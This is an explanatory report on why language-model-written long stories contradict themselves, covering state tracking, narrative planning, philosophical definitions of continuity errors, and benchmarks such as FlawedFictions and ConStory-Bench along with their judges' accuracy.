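# Contradictions in long AI-written stories and what they show about how language models track a changing world

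## What a long story requires a language model to remember

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write stories many thousands of words long, but those stories often contradict themselves. For example, a door that one character locked may be open in the next chapter, or a traveller may know a secret that nobody told her. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 story prompts to a range of models and searched the resulting stories for contradictions. In one story, a patient is named Michael Johnson in his hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identity card.

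A statement that conflicts in this way with facts established elsewhere in the story is a continuity error. These errors have persisted while machine-written fiction has improved in other respects. In *Text-to-Text Automatic Story Generation*, Ma, Susilo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on the subject and found that stories had become much longer and better, but that coherence and consistent characters were still among the open problems.

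### Writing one token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text, until the story ends. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the arithmetic. The probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens is a product,

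$$P(\text{text})=p(w_1)\cdot p(w_2\mid w_1)\cdot p(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)\cdots p(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

in which $w_1$ is the first token, $w_2$ the second and so on, and each factor is the probability of one token given every token before it. Training adjusts the model so that this product comes out high for the texts in its training data. The formula has no term for doors, patients or plots. A continuity error is a run of tokens that the model rated likely enough even though something earlier rules it out. Once the error is on the page it counts like everything else, and the next sentence has to follow from both the hospital file and the identity card.

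A model's context is the text it can draw on when it computes the next token, and its context window is the most text it can take in. Anthropic likens the window to a "working memory" in *Context windows*, a page of documentation for developers who use Claude. The window includes the response the model is still writing, so a story uses up space as it grows. Anthropic also warns there that more context is not automatically better.

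Context windows have grown quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) announced an increase from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, or around 75,000 words, which is enough to fit *The Great Gatsby* at 72,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), that model, released in September 2026, has a window of a million tokens and can write up to 128,000 in one response. At the 2023 ratio of words to tokens, a response of that length would be as long as a novel, at about 96,000 words.

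These figures count against the simplest explanation of the errors, which is that the story no longer fits in the model's context window. Li and colleagues asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Ten thousand words is roughly 13,000 tokens, and the 2023 window could hold seven times that many. When a model with such a window changes the patient's name from Michael Johnson to Robert Wilson, the original name is still in its context.

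Many models now write a chain of thought before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term for the intermediate steps that a model produces before its final output. For a story, the chain might contain a plot outline or a note of who is in which room. The model produces the chain as tokens, just as it produces the story, and has those tokens in its context when it begins the prose.

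### What happens inside the model

Most of today's leading models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network passes numbers through a stack of layers, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. In a transformer every token in the context has its own vector, a list of numbers that typically runs to several thousand entries. At the start this vector encodes only which token it belongs to and where that token stands in the text. Each layer then adds two things to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the step in one line:

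$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. To compute the attention term, the model compares the current token's vector with those of earlier tokens, gives each a weight, and takes a weighted average of information from them. The feed-forward term is computed from the current token's vector alone. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

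Suppose a story has reached the words "she felt in the pocket and pulled out the". The final "the" doesn't indicate what the pocket holds. But if the pocket holds a letter, the vector for "the" has to make "letter" more likely than "keys" by the last layer, and that information can reach the vector only through attention.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that the attention units at any token read only from that token and earlier ones. Later parts of a story therefore cannot change the vectors at earlier points. If a letter goes into a desk on page 2 and comes out on page 40, the vectors from page 2 remain unchanged. The newer fact can be stored only in the vectors at later tokens, and the model has to give it precedence over the old one whenever the letter comes up again.

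### A letter, a desk and a coat

Four sentences are enough to show what this demands.

*Nora put the letter in the desk while Paul watched. That evening, with Paul beside her, she moved it to the pocket of the grey coat she was wearing. Paul went upstairs to pack. Nora gave the coat to Ruth, a neighbour, who wore it home.*

| After the sentence | Place of the letter | Holder | Who knows where it is |
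|---|---|---|---|
| Nora put the letter in the desk … | Desk | No one | Nora, Paul |
| … she moved it to the pocket … | Coat pocket, Nora's house | Nora | Nora, Paul |
| Paul went upstairs … | Coat pocket, Nora's house | Nora | Nora, Paul |
| Nora gave the coat to Ruth … | Coat pocket, Ruth's house | Ruth | Nora |

Each row is part of a world state, which is everything that is true at a given point in a story or an environment, including who is where, who holds what and who knows what. A full world state would also include the desk, the weather and Paul's suitcase. State tracking means working out the current world state from a starting description and the changes that followed.

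*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates state tracking from recall: a system may retrieve every relevant fact perfectly and still have to work out which of them currently holds. A model that recalled all four sentences word for word would have three locations for the letter: in a desk, in a pocket of the coat Nora is wearing and, by inference, in a pocket of the coat when Ruth is wearing it. Only the first two are stated, and both are out of date. The sentence that moves the letter to Ruth's house doesn't mention the letter, which moves because it is in the coat. Paul's trip upstairs doesn't affect where the letter is, but it determines what he will know one sentence later.

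If Paul then comes down and takes the letter from the desk, the story contradicts itself. If he asks for Ruth's address so that he can fetch the letter, every object is in the right place, but the story is still wrong because he has no way of knowing where the letter is. If he searches the house for the grey coat, he is mistaken but the story is consistent. A writer therefore has to keep track of what is true separately from what each character believes, and a character can stay mistaken for any length of time.

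To catch such faults, a reader has to track the same details, which is slow across thousands of long stories. Researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that finds or scores faults in a text. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini. The judge is a transformer with the story in its context, so it too can lose track of the letter.

### Generators with an explicit world

Older story generators stored something like the table above as a data structure. Planning programs of this kind once dominated the field, according to Ma and colleagues. James Meehan built an early related program, Tale-Spin, in the 1970s. It produced Aesop-style fables by simulating a small world and inferring, moment by moment, what each character should do. Meehan noted that the stories could be short and oddly structured when the facts of the simulated world did not support the action the user had in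 mind.

Riedl and Young (2014), in *Narrative Planning*, treated the whole story as a plan. Their program receives a list of facts that hold at the opening, a list of facts that must hold at the end, and a library of actions. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards. In roughly their notation, with ¬ for "not", Nora's gift would read:

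- **Action:** Give(Nora, Ruth, coat)
- **Precondition:** has(Nora, coat)
- **Effects:** has(Ruth, coat), ¬has(Nora, coat)

The planner works backwards from the ending. In one of Riedl and Young's examples, the President must end up corrupt. The planner picks an action, Bribe, whose effects include corruption, and casts a villain as the briber. The villain needs money for the bribe and has none, so the planner adds an earlier step in which a hero gives him some. Riedl and Young also required a motive for every deliberate action, so the planner adds a step before that in which the villain coerces the hero. If another action could take the money away between the gift and the bribe, the planner treats it as a threat. It then reorders the steps, or abandons that version of the story and tries another. A plan is complete only when every action's preconditions hold at the time of the action.

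Under rules like these, Paul cannot take the letter from the desk, because that action requires the letter to be there and the list of facts has it in the coat. But the rules prevent only the contradictions that someone has written them to cover. Riedl and Young gave the planner a marker for what a character intends but none for what a character believes, so an author who cared about Paul's mistaken belief would have to add it by hand as extra facts.

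A story also needs more than consistency. Riedl and Young considered how an ordinary planner might use a king, a knight and a princess to reach an ending in which the king is dead and the princess is locked in a tower. It could have the princess kill the king and then lock herself in. The planner's rules allow every step, but a reader would be baffled, so Riedl and Young added motives.

A short tale about Aladdin took about 12.3 hours to generate, most of them spent on freeing computer memory, even with guidance written for this one story world. With only general-purpose guidance, the program ran out of memory before it finished. Every character in a finished plan achieves all of their goals, so nobody can try something and fail. The prose came from templates and sounds mechanical, as in "Aladdin slays the dragon. The dragon is dead."

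Riedl and Young use two terms from literary theory to separate a story's events from its telling. The *fabula* is the full sequence of events in the story world, in the order they happen. The *sjuzet* is the selection of those events that the narration presents, in the order the teller chooses. Their planner builds the fabula first and leaves the telling to a separate program. A language model goes straight to the telling. It needs no library of actions, and it can write dialogue, failure, comedy and flashbacks about any world a user names. But it has no code that records that the letter is in the coat, or that checks an action's preconditions before the next sentence appears. Unless someone adds a record from outside, whatever fabula the model has consists of the text so far and the vectors it computes from that text.

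### Stories and agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps, usually by calling software tools. The model writes a command, and the software runs it and adds the result to the context as text. After an hour of work, the context holds a long account of a changing world, and the next command is more text that must be consistent with that account.

An agent might save a report in a folder called Drafts, rename the folder Archive ten steps later, and later try to open the report in Drafts. As with the letter and the coat, the report did not appear in the command that renamed the folder. Fan and colleagues use the term "state drift" for cases where an agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of the world state even though the correct information is in its context.

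A story's contradictions and an agent's mistakes about its environment may be the same failure. One reason to think so is that the same transformer can write the story and run the agent, generating one token at a time in both cases. It can also make either kind of error when the right information is in its context.

There are also reasons to doubt it. An agent's environment exists outside the text, so a command that looks for the report in Drafts returns an error message. When Paul takes the letter from the desk, the story continues without one. Fiction also allows repairs that an environment does not. A later paragraph can remove the contradiction by revealing that Ruth found the letter and slipped it back into the desk, but no explanation will put the report back in Drafts. Training may widen the difference between agent work and fiction. Bengio and colleagues describe a method that rewards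 models for answers that software can verify, as in mathematics and computer code. Much of an agent's work can be checked this way, but it is much harder to devise such a check for a novel.

If one weakness in state tracking causes both failures, then models that lose track of the letter should also tend to lose track of the report, and an explicit, up-to-date list of the world state should help with both. If stories go wrong mainly for some other reason, for instance because the model produces a sentence that suits the genre instead of one that fits the facts, then such a list could make an agent more reliable without improving the fiction much.

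## What counts as a continuity error

Anyone who wants to count contradictions or find their cause needs a way to tell a real contradiction from a character's lie or a plot twist. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) offer a formal test in *Finding Flawed Fictions*. They start with examples from film and television of plot holes, the wider class of faults in a story's logic. In *Titanic*, Jack mentions fishing at Lake Wissota, a man-made lake created five years after the ship sank. In *The Dark Knight Rises*, a team of police officers spends months underground and walks out clean-shaven. In *Game of Thrones*, the prophecies of a mysterious woman named Quaithe never play out.

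Sclar and colleagues focus on continuity errors, which they consider the most general kind of plot hole. A character who acts against her established motives contradicts what readers know about her, and an impossible event contradicts what readers know about the story's world.

### A formal definition

Sclar and colleagues treat a story $f$ as a set of propositions, $\mathcal{F}$, that are true in its fictional world. A proposition $\phi_e$ is a continuity error if

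$$\text{isTrue}(f,\ \mathcal{F}\setminus\{\phi_e\}) \implies \text{isTrue}(f,\ \neg\phi_e)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}\setminus\{\phi_e\}$ is the set $\mathcal{F}$ without $\phi_e$, and ¬ means "not". In words, a statement is an error if the rest of the story implies it is false.

We can test whether a sentence is a continuity error by leaving it out and checking whether the story's other sentences imply that it is false. For example, a story might say that Nora moved her letter from the desk to her coat pocket and gave the coat to Ruth, who wore it home. If the next sentence says that Paul takes the letter from the desk, we check whether the other sentences imply that he didn't.

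Strictly speaking, they don't, because no sentence in the story rules out that the letter slipped from the pocket and Nora put it back in the desk. Readers assume that a letter travels with the coat it is in and stays there unless something happens to it. Sclar and colleagues make the same point about *Citizen Kane*. Kane dies alone, yet reporters spend the film trying to find out what he meant by his dying word, "Rosebud". This is a plot hole only for a viewer who assumes that nobody hears the last word of a man who dies alone.

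A usable definition therefore has to include some of the reader's own beliefs, but not all of them. Most readers believe that dogs cannot speak, for example, yet a talking dog in a fable is not a continuity error. Sclar and colleagues drew on the philosopher David Lewis to decide which beliefs carry over into a story.

### What readers may add to a story

Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, asked what makes a statement true in a story when the text doesn't contain it. His answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. He takes the worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact and picks out those that differ least from our own. Whatever holds in them is true in the story. By this rule, as Sclar and colleagues explain, Sherlock Holmes lives closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo. Conan Doyle never wrote this, but Baker Street is closer to Paddington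 in the real London, and nothing in the stories suggests that their London is laid out differently.

Lewis also offered a version in which the comparison is with the world as the author's community believed it to be. Badura and Berto illustrate the difference in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* with a medieval tale whose author never mentions astronomy. Under this version of Lewis's account, the Sun goes round the Earth in the tale because everyone at the time took that for granted.

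Some cases depend on which version we use. Jack's fishing trip in *Titanic* contradicts real-world facts but not viewers' beliefs, since hardly any viewers know when Lake Wissota was created. An LLM judge may well have learned the date, and could then report an error that almost no viewer would notice. But shared beliefs are an imperfect standard too. Badura and Berto imagine an opponent of the Nazis who writes a novel in Nazi Germany with a Jewish hero. If the community's beliefs count as true in the novel, then the hero is inferior in the novel, even though the author rejects that belief.

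Sclar and colleagues use the reader's beliefs. Their extended definition adds one term:

$$\text{isTrue}(f,\mathcal{F}\setminus\{\phi_e\})\ \wedge\ \text{isTrue}(f,\mathsf{TF}(\mathcal{F}\setminus\{\phi_e\}))\implies\text{isTrue}(f,\neg\phi_e)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and $\mathsf{TF}(\dots)$ stands for the beliefs that carry over. A belief carries over if the rest of the story fits the reader's picture of the world more easily with it than without it. The belief that letters stay in pockets passes this test, so Paul's discovery of the letter in the desk now counts as an error.

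### Watson's wound

Lewis's best-known example of an inconsistent story concerns Dr Watson, who came home from Afghanistan with a war wound. Nolan recounts in *Impossible Fictions Part I* that the wound is in Watson's shoulder in *A Study in Scarlet* and apparently in his leg in *The Sign of Four*, and neither book suggests that he had two wounds. No possible world fits both books, so Lewis's rule has no worlds to check statements against, and every statement counts as true in the Holmes stories. Classical logic has the same awkward feature, since a contradiction implies every proposition.

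The formal definition has this problem too. Suppose we leave out a harmless statement, such as that Holmes lives on Baker Street. The remaining statements still contradict each other about the wound, and since a contradiction implies anything, they imply that Holmes does not live on Baker Street. Read literally, the definition counts every statement in an inconsistent story as an error. Sclar and colleagues recognise that treating everything as true is too harsh on a story with one accidental slip, but they leave it to others to fix the definition formally.

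Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, divides an inconsistent story into consistent fragments and asks what is true in each. At first he counted a statement as true in the whole story only if it was true in every fragment. Watson's wound is in his shoulder in one fragment and in his leg in another, so under this rule it is true that he has a wound, but not that it is in either place. Lewis came to prefer counting a statement as true if it is true in at least one fragment. It is then true that Watson has a wound in his shoulder and true that he has one in his leg, but not true that he has a wound in both, because no fragment contains the two together.

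We can use the same idea to fix the definition by counting a statement as an error if some *consistent* part of the rest of the story implies that it is false. The statement about Baker Street is then no longer an error. The two statements about the wound are both errors, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. Nolan contrasts this with Wikipedia, where at least one of two contradictory articles has the facts wrong, whereas there are no facts about Watson apart from what Conan Doyle wrote.

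Nolan also doubts whether the example is a contradiction, because Watson could have had two wounds. Many apparent continuity errors can be explained away like this. In a film, a half-burned cigarette may be almost whole a few seconds later, and the character could in principle have swapped it by sleight of hand. Nolan thinks viewers should usually accept that the film is slightly inconsistent instead of inventing a trick. That seems right, but it means that calling something an error is a matter of judgement, and the case for doing so is weaker when there is a more natural explanation.

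### Nineteen kinds of error

ConStory-Bench, the benchmark Li and colleagues built around their 2,000 story prompts, divides continuity errors into five categories with 19 subtypes and gives its LLM judge written instructions for each. The categories are based on the part of the story in which the error occurs, such as its timeline or its characters. For finding a cause, it is more useful to ask what the writer failed to do, so the last column of the table groups the subtypes that way. This grouping is new to this report and is not part of ConStory-Bench, and some subtypes could go in more than one group.

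| Category | Subtype | Typical case | What the writer failed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot logic | Absolute time contradictions | Snow on a hot July afternoon | Keep time and distance consistent |
| | Duration contradictions | Two lengths for the same journey | Keep time and distance consistent |
| | Simultaneity contradictions | A person or object in two places at once | Update a changed fact |
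| | Causeless effects | A vital object that appears without introduction | Fulfil a promise to the reader |
| | Causal logic violations | An effect that its cause could not produce | Update a changed fact |
| | Abandoned plot elements | A mystery that drops out of the story | Fulfil a promise to the reader |
| Characterization | Memory contradictions | A woman who does not recognise an old friend | Track who knows what |
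| | Knowledge contradictions | A medieval character with modern ideas | Track who knows what |
| | Skill fluctuations | An ability that comes and goes | Keep a fixed fact |
| | Forgotten abilities | A power that would solve the problem but goes unused | Fulfil a promise to the reader |
| World-building and setting | Core rules violations | Magic that exceeds its own limits | Keep a fixed fact |
| | Social norms violations | A peasant who insults the king and suffers nothing | Keep a fixed fact |
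| | Geographical contradictions | A city that changes position | Keep time and distance consistent |
| Factual and detail consistency | Appearance mismatches | Green eyes that turn brown | Keep a fixed fact |
| | Nomenclature confusions | Captain Richardson, later Captain Robinson | Keep a fixed fact |
| | Quantitative mismatches | An army whose size changes between chapters | Keep a fixed fact |
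| Narrative and style | Perspective confusions | "I" becomes "he" within a scene | Not a state error |
| | Tone inconsistencies | Slapstick in the middle of a funeral | Not a state error |
| | Style shifts | Prose that suddenly becomes much simpler | Not a state error |

The largest group consists of facts that should never have changed, such as a character's eye colour. To keep these consistent, the writer only has to look up or remember an earlier sentence. When a fact does change, the writer must combine the old fact with everything that has happened since. ConStory-Bench has no subtype specifically for failures to update a fact. If Ruth takes a letter home and Paul later picks it up from the desk, the judge would probably classify the mistake as a simultaneity contradiction, along with cases in which nothing had moved. A model that is good at recall and poor at updating could therefore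 have much the same error profile as a model with the opposite weakness.

Knowledge raises a similar difficulty. The instructions for knowledge contradictions deal mostly with education and historical period, as with a medieval character who uses modern vocabulary. Only one of the five items on the judge's list covers information that a character had no way to obtain. That item would apply if Paul asked for Ruth's address so that he could fetch the letter.

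The broken promises are plot holes, but they need not be continuity errors. When a story drops a mystery, no two statements conflict. A sword that turns up without introduction is clumsy, but it doesn't contradict anything earlier in the story. Forgotten abilities are a borderline case. If a healer lets her brother die without trying to help, a reader who assumes that people use the powers they have could call it a contradiction, but she may have had a reason not to act.

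Changes of tone, style or narrative viewpoint do not alter the world state. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between these errors and the other four categories, which suggests that they arise differently. A total that includes them and the broken promises counts consistency faults in general, so it overstates how often a model contradicts its own world state. Changes in a character's personality are harder to classify, because people's personalities do change.

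### Lies, twists and magic

Some passages only look like errors. In one folk tale from Sclar and colleagues' collection, trolls fill Halvor's cottage every Christmas Eve. One year a traveller stays there with a white bear, which chases the trolls away. The next year a troll asks whether Halvor still has his big cat, meaning the bear. Halvor answers that she is at home under the stove, with seven kittens fiercer than she is, and the trolls never come back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, reported a continuity error because the bear belonged to the traveller, but Sclar and colleagues point out that Halvor is bluffing.

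The definition gives the right result for the bluff if the reader applies it to the right proposition, which is that Halvor *said* he had the bear. In another tale, a merchant promises a poor woman many days' supply of food for a pearl. She goes home with a full load, but he does not keep the rest of his promise. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled this an inconsistency in the merchant's character, but he was lying. In both cases the mistake occurs in turning sentences into propositions, a step that comes before any logic and that the formal definition takes for granted.

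A narrator's lies are harder to discount, because readers often have only the narrator's word. Badura and Berto treat a narrator's statements as true by default, which allows for exceptions. Lewis discusses a song in which a stockman, Ugly Dave, boasts of his riding and shearing until he is "duke of every blasted thing". The singer is pretending to be a man telling boastful lies, so it is true in the song that Dave boasts, but his achievements are a fiction inside the fiction. Listeners can tell that he is lying because the boasts become absurd. A contradiction alone would be weaker evidence, since it might be the author's mistake. Nolan mentions other signs of an unreliable narrator, such as self-serving excuses or a glimpse of events through another character's eyes.

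When a story has a late twist, whether something counts as an error depends on how much of the story the reader has seen. Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue in *Elusive Fictional Truth* (2022) that some things are true in a story only by default, and stop being true once readers notice a possibility they could previously ignore. Badura and Berto use a formal model of belief revision, in which readers rank the possible versions of events by plausibility and fall back on a less plausible one when new information rules out their favourite. If the last page reveals that Ruth slipped the letter back into the desk, Paul's discovery was consistent all along. The formal definition gives this result because it uses every proposition in the story, but a reader who applied it at the end of chapter three would have reported an error.

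The extended definition can wrongly count a magical event as an error if nothing else in the story is magical. In an Indian folk tale, a talking dog, Kulloo, asks before he dies to be buried carefully, because he will save his master's life once more. After his burial he appears in court and gives evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged his return as an error on the grounds that the story had no supernatural elements to explain it, although the dog had been talking from the start. Sclar and colleagues rightly reject this objection. But the definition requires leaving out the suspect statement when deciding which ordinary beliefs carry over to the story. If Kulloo's return were the only magical event, nothing else in the tale would displace the belief that dead dogs stay dead, and his return would count as an error.

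To judge what is true in a story, readers need knowledge of other stories as well as beliefs about the real world. Lewis argues that readers learn about dragons from many stories, so the dragon Scrulch breathes fire even if his own tale doesn't mention it. Someone who has read other folk tales likewise expects ghosts and talking animals. The same event can therefore be an error in one genre but not in another. Sclar and colleagues had a model retell an old tale in a modern suburb, and counted it as an error that a farmer's horse speaks to him without surprising him. This seems harsh, because in the same story a fox knocks on the farmer's door and ties his shoelaces together, and most readers would recognise a fable.

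Stories leave some questions about their worlds unanswered. In *The Lord of the Rings*, as Badura and Berto observe, it is neither true nor false that Frodo has an even number of hairs on his feet. Other gaps are deliberate, such as Nolan's example of whether Caesar's ghost in *Julius Caesar* is a spirit or Brutus's delusion. A later sentence that fills a gap contradicts nothing, and there is an error only if the story then gives a different answer. Judges can go wrong by filling the gap themselves. In one tale, God tells the angels to bring him another man with the same name as an oil dealer, and the man turns out to be Kungra, a vegetable seller. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported that the names didn't match, but the story never names the oil dealer.

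### Contradictions on purpose

The definition ignores the author's intent, and some authors contradict themselves on purpose. In Graham Priest's short story *Sylvan's Box*, the narrator opens a box that is completely empty and also has a small figurine in it. Nolan separates contradictions like this, which are integral to a story, from inadvertent ones like Watson's wound. Lewis's fragments work badly for Priest's story because the box is empty in one fragment and holds a figurine in another, and the narrator has no reason to be amazed in either.

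Some philosophers say that the narrator is deluded, which would make the story consistent. Badura and Berto reply that he checks the box by touch and that a colleague sees the same thing. If they are right, the statements about the box meet the formal definition but aren't mistakes. A continuity error in the ordinary sense must therefore be a conflict that serves no purpose in the story. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate intentional contradictions, including those behind surprise endings, from real errors.

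### Treating earlier text as true

The formal definition identifies two conflicting statements but not which one is the error. Li and colleagues treat the earlier text as true and have the judge check later text against it. This makes sense for a language model that writes from front to back, because the earlier sentence is already fixed when the model writes the later one. Lewis made a similar choice for Isaac Asimov's *The End of Eternity*, which he thought became inconsistent when its account of time travel changed. He suggested that the book without its final chapters might serve as a consistent fragment.

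The rule can mark the wrong statement as the error. Suppose a patient is called Michael Johnson once, in his hospital file, and Robert Wilson for the remaining thirty pages. An editor would correct the file, but the rule treats the thirty pages as wrong. The rule also affects any finding about where in a story errors occur, because it always places the contradiction at the later statement, even when the earlier one was the mistake.

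The examples that Li and colleagues chose to illustrate their method show how easily the judge can find a contradiction in a consistent story. In one, a box of books has a label dated 1983, and a character, Caroline, recalls that her grandmother gave the books away when Caroline was at school in the late 1970s. The judge treated this as a contradiction, but Caroline may be misremembering. In another, the narrator has been hitchhiking "since I was twenty-one, a full decade before the millennium turned", and later tells someone that it has been about six years. The judge took the first remark to mean that the narrator had been hitchhiking for ten years, but it means that the hitchhiking began around 1990, so six years is correct if the conversation takes place in about 1996.

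Flashbacks are especially likely to be mistaken for continuity errors, because they tell events out of order. In a third example, a musician lives beneath the ruins of a forgotten opera house. Nine paragraphs later, a sentence that begins "It happened on a night when" describes the opera house as full of life. The judge reported that a ruin had become a working theatre, but the sentence reads much more like the start of a memory from before the building fell into ruin. A model that tells every story in strict order would avoid this kind of false alarm, and could look more consistent than a model that uses flashbacks well.

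## How contradictions are detected and counted

A judge may report too many contradictions if it mistakes a flashback for an error, or too few if it overlooks a changed name. To measure these mistakes, researchers plant errors in stories so that they know in advance which errors are there.

### Planting an error in an old story

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov also built a test called FlawedFictions from fairy tales, myths and other short stories in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Their method takes a fact from the opening of a story and makes the rest contradict it. A language model divides the story into three acts, lists the facts that the first act establishes, and scores each from 1 to 4 for its importance to the later acts. The method uses only facts scored 2 or 3, because negating a trivial fact changes nothing and negating a central one turns the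 story into nonsense.

Suppose the first act says that a miller's daughter is blind. A model rewrites the whole tale so that she can see, changing any other details that depend on her blindness. A program then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. In the resulting tale, the daughter is blind at the start but might read a letter near the end.

Rewriting doesn't always produce a contradiction, so the method has two filters. A story passes the first if a model, shown the altered lines that the program has marked, finds a continuity error in at least four of five attempts. At least three people then check each remaining story. They accepted 207 of some 300 stories, or about 70%. Ahuja and colleagues added 207 unaltered stories, for a total of 414 averaging 731 words. They also made a harder set of 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words.

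A model taking the test must state whether the story contains an error. In a stricter version, it must also identify at least one sentence that contains the error and one that the error contradicts. A program that always answers "no error" gets about half the marks on both versions.

| | Short stories: yes or no | Short stories: located | Long stories: yes or no | Long stories: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
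| Human readers | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, with chain of thought | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The human readers were nine undergraduates studying English, who read 50 of the stories. They raised fewer false alarms than the best models but missed more errors, usually because they overlooked a detail. The models more often misread the text. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly reported a contradiction in a story where a character says he will not try any suit more than once and then tries on several suits.

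Ahuja and colleagues also tried a simple program that compares sentences two at a time, without the rest of the story. It scored 0.04 at locating errors. One sentence can put a letter in a desk and another can put it in a coat pocket without contradiction if somebody moved it in between, but the program could not take that into account.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help. When Ahuja and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high, its chain of thought grew from under 1,000 tokens to over 5,000. Its yes-or-no accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.63, but its score for locating errors fell from 0.52 to 0.47. One difficulty is the number of sentence pairs that could conflict, which is 1,225 in a 50-sentence story and 19,900 in a 200-sentence story.

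These scores are for models from early 2025 and earlier, and a much smaller model has since scored higher after training. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on part of FlawedFictions by rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on stories not used in training rose from 57% to 89%. A variant that also penalised long answers reached 93.6%, although the test contained only about 62 stories.

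That variant used six tokens per story, barely more than the answer itself. It may have learned something other than how to follow a plot. A model rewrote lines in every flawed story in the set but none in the unaltered stories, so a trained model could score well by recognising the rewriting. The evidence for this is indirect, and any such cue can't be very easy to find, since a second model, Qwen 3 4B, reached only 60% after similar training.

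Running a judge on unaltered stories gives a rough estimate of its false alarm rate. Ahuja and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the human-written originals, with a second model call to verify its findings. This setup flagged an error in 14% of the short stories and 31% of 200 fairy tales. Some of those tales may contradict themselves, but probably fewer than 31% do.

### ConStory-Checker

Counting contradictions requires a list of them, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't provide. Li and colleagues built ConStory-Checker to produce this list in four stages, with o4-mini as the judge.

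1. **Extraction.** The judge goes through the story with a separate set of instructions for each of the five error categories and picks out passages that might conflict with others. In one story it picked out a description of Dorian's "blue eyes" and, eleven paragraphs later, a line about the "matching emerald eyes" of Dorian and his twin.
2. **Pairing.** It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
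3. **Evidence.** For each contradictory pair, it records both quotations with their positions, its reasoning and the type of error, which for Dorian's eyes is an appearance mismatch.
4. **Report.** It puts the results into a standard file that other software can read.

The quotations are the method's best feature because they let a reader look up both passages and decide whether the judge was right, which is harder with only a consistency score.

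To test the checker, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, generate 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. The checker reported 622 errors, 550 of which were planted. Its precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was 0.884 (550/622). Its recall, the share of planted errors that it found, was 0.550 (550/1,000). Two professional web novelists also searched the stories for errors.

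| Category | Planted errors | Checker's reports | Correct reports | Checker's recall | Average human recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization | 200 | 126 | 121 | 0.605 | 0.242 |
| Factual and detail consistency | 200 | 148 | 125 | 0.625 | 0.068 |
| Narrative and style | 200 | 76 | 70 | 0.350 | 0.090 |
| Timeline and plot logic | 200 | 147 | 120 | 0.600 | 0.203 |
| World-building and setting | 200 | 125 | 114 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
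| All | 1,000 | 622 | 550 | 0.550 | 0.139 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the checker is much better than human experts, but the novelists' scores probably show how much people miss when they hurry. The novelists earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. At ten hours a day, they had six minutes to read each story, find its errors, copy out the quotations and write the explanations. The students who read FlawedFictions did as well as the best model. Li and colleagues also put human recall at 17.1% in their text and don't explain why this differs from the table.

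### What missed errors do to a count

If a judge always had the precision and recall that ConStory-Checker had in this test, its counts would be easy to correct. A story with ten real errors would produce 5.5 correct reports and about 0.7 false ones, or 6.2 in all, so multiplying any count by 1.6 would recover the true number. Every model's count would be too low by the same proportion, so the ranking of models would be right.

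But recall probably differs between models. Suppose one model makes ten obvious errors and the judge finds 60% of them, while another makes twelve subtle errors and the judge finds 40%. If there are no false alarms, the judge reports six errors for the first model and about five for the second, so the worse model looks better. A model that writes more fluently could therefore score better without being more consistent.

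Recall also differs between kinds of error. Li and colleagues planted equal numbers of errors in every category, but the checker reported 148 factual errors and only 76 errors of narrative and style. A study that used this checker to measure which errors are most common would therefore count more factual errors even if both kinds were equally common.

The precision figure of 0.884 doesn't carry over to ordinary stories either. It was measured on stories with an average of five planted errors each, and precision may be quite different where errors are rare. The 72 incorrect reports in the validation test come to 0.36 per story, but for 14 of the 21 systems in the main results, the checker reported fewer than 0.36 errors per story in total. Either it raised far fewer false alarms on those stories, or many of the 72 were real contradictions that Qwen had written by accident.

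### Error density

A story of 10,000 words has more room for mistakes than one of 2,000, so Li and colleagues divide the number of errors by the length. They call the result Consistency Error Density, or CED. For a story $i$ by model $m$, with $e$ errors and $w$ words, the error density is

$$\text{CED}_{m,i}=\frac{e_{m,i}}{w_{m,i}/10{,}000}$$

A story of 8,000 words with two errors has a density of 2/0.8, or 2.5 errors per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average density across its stories.

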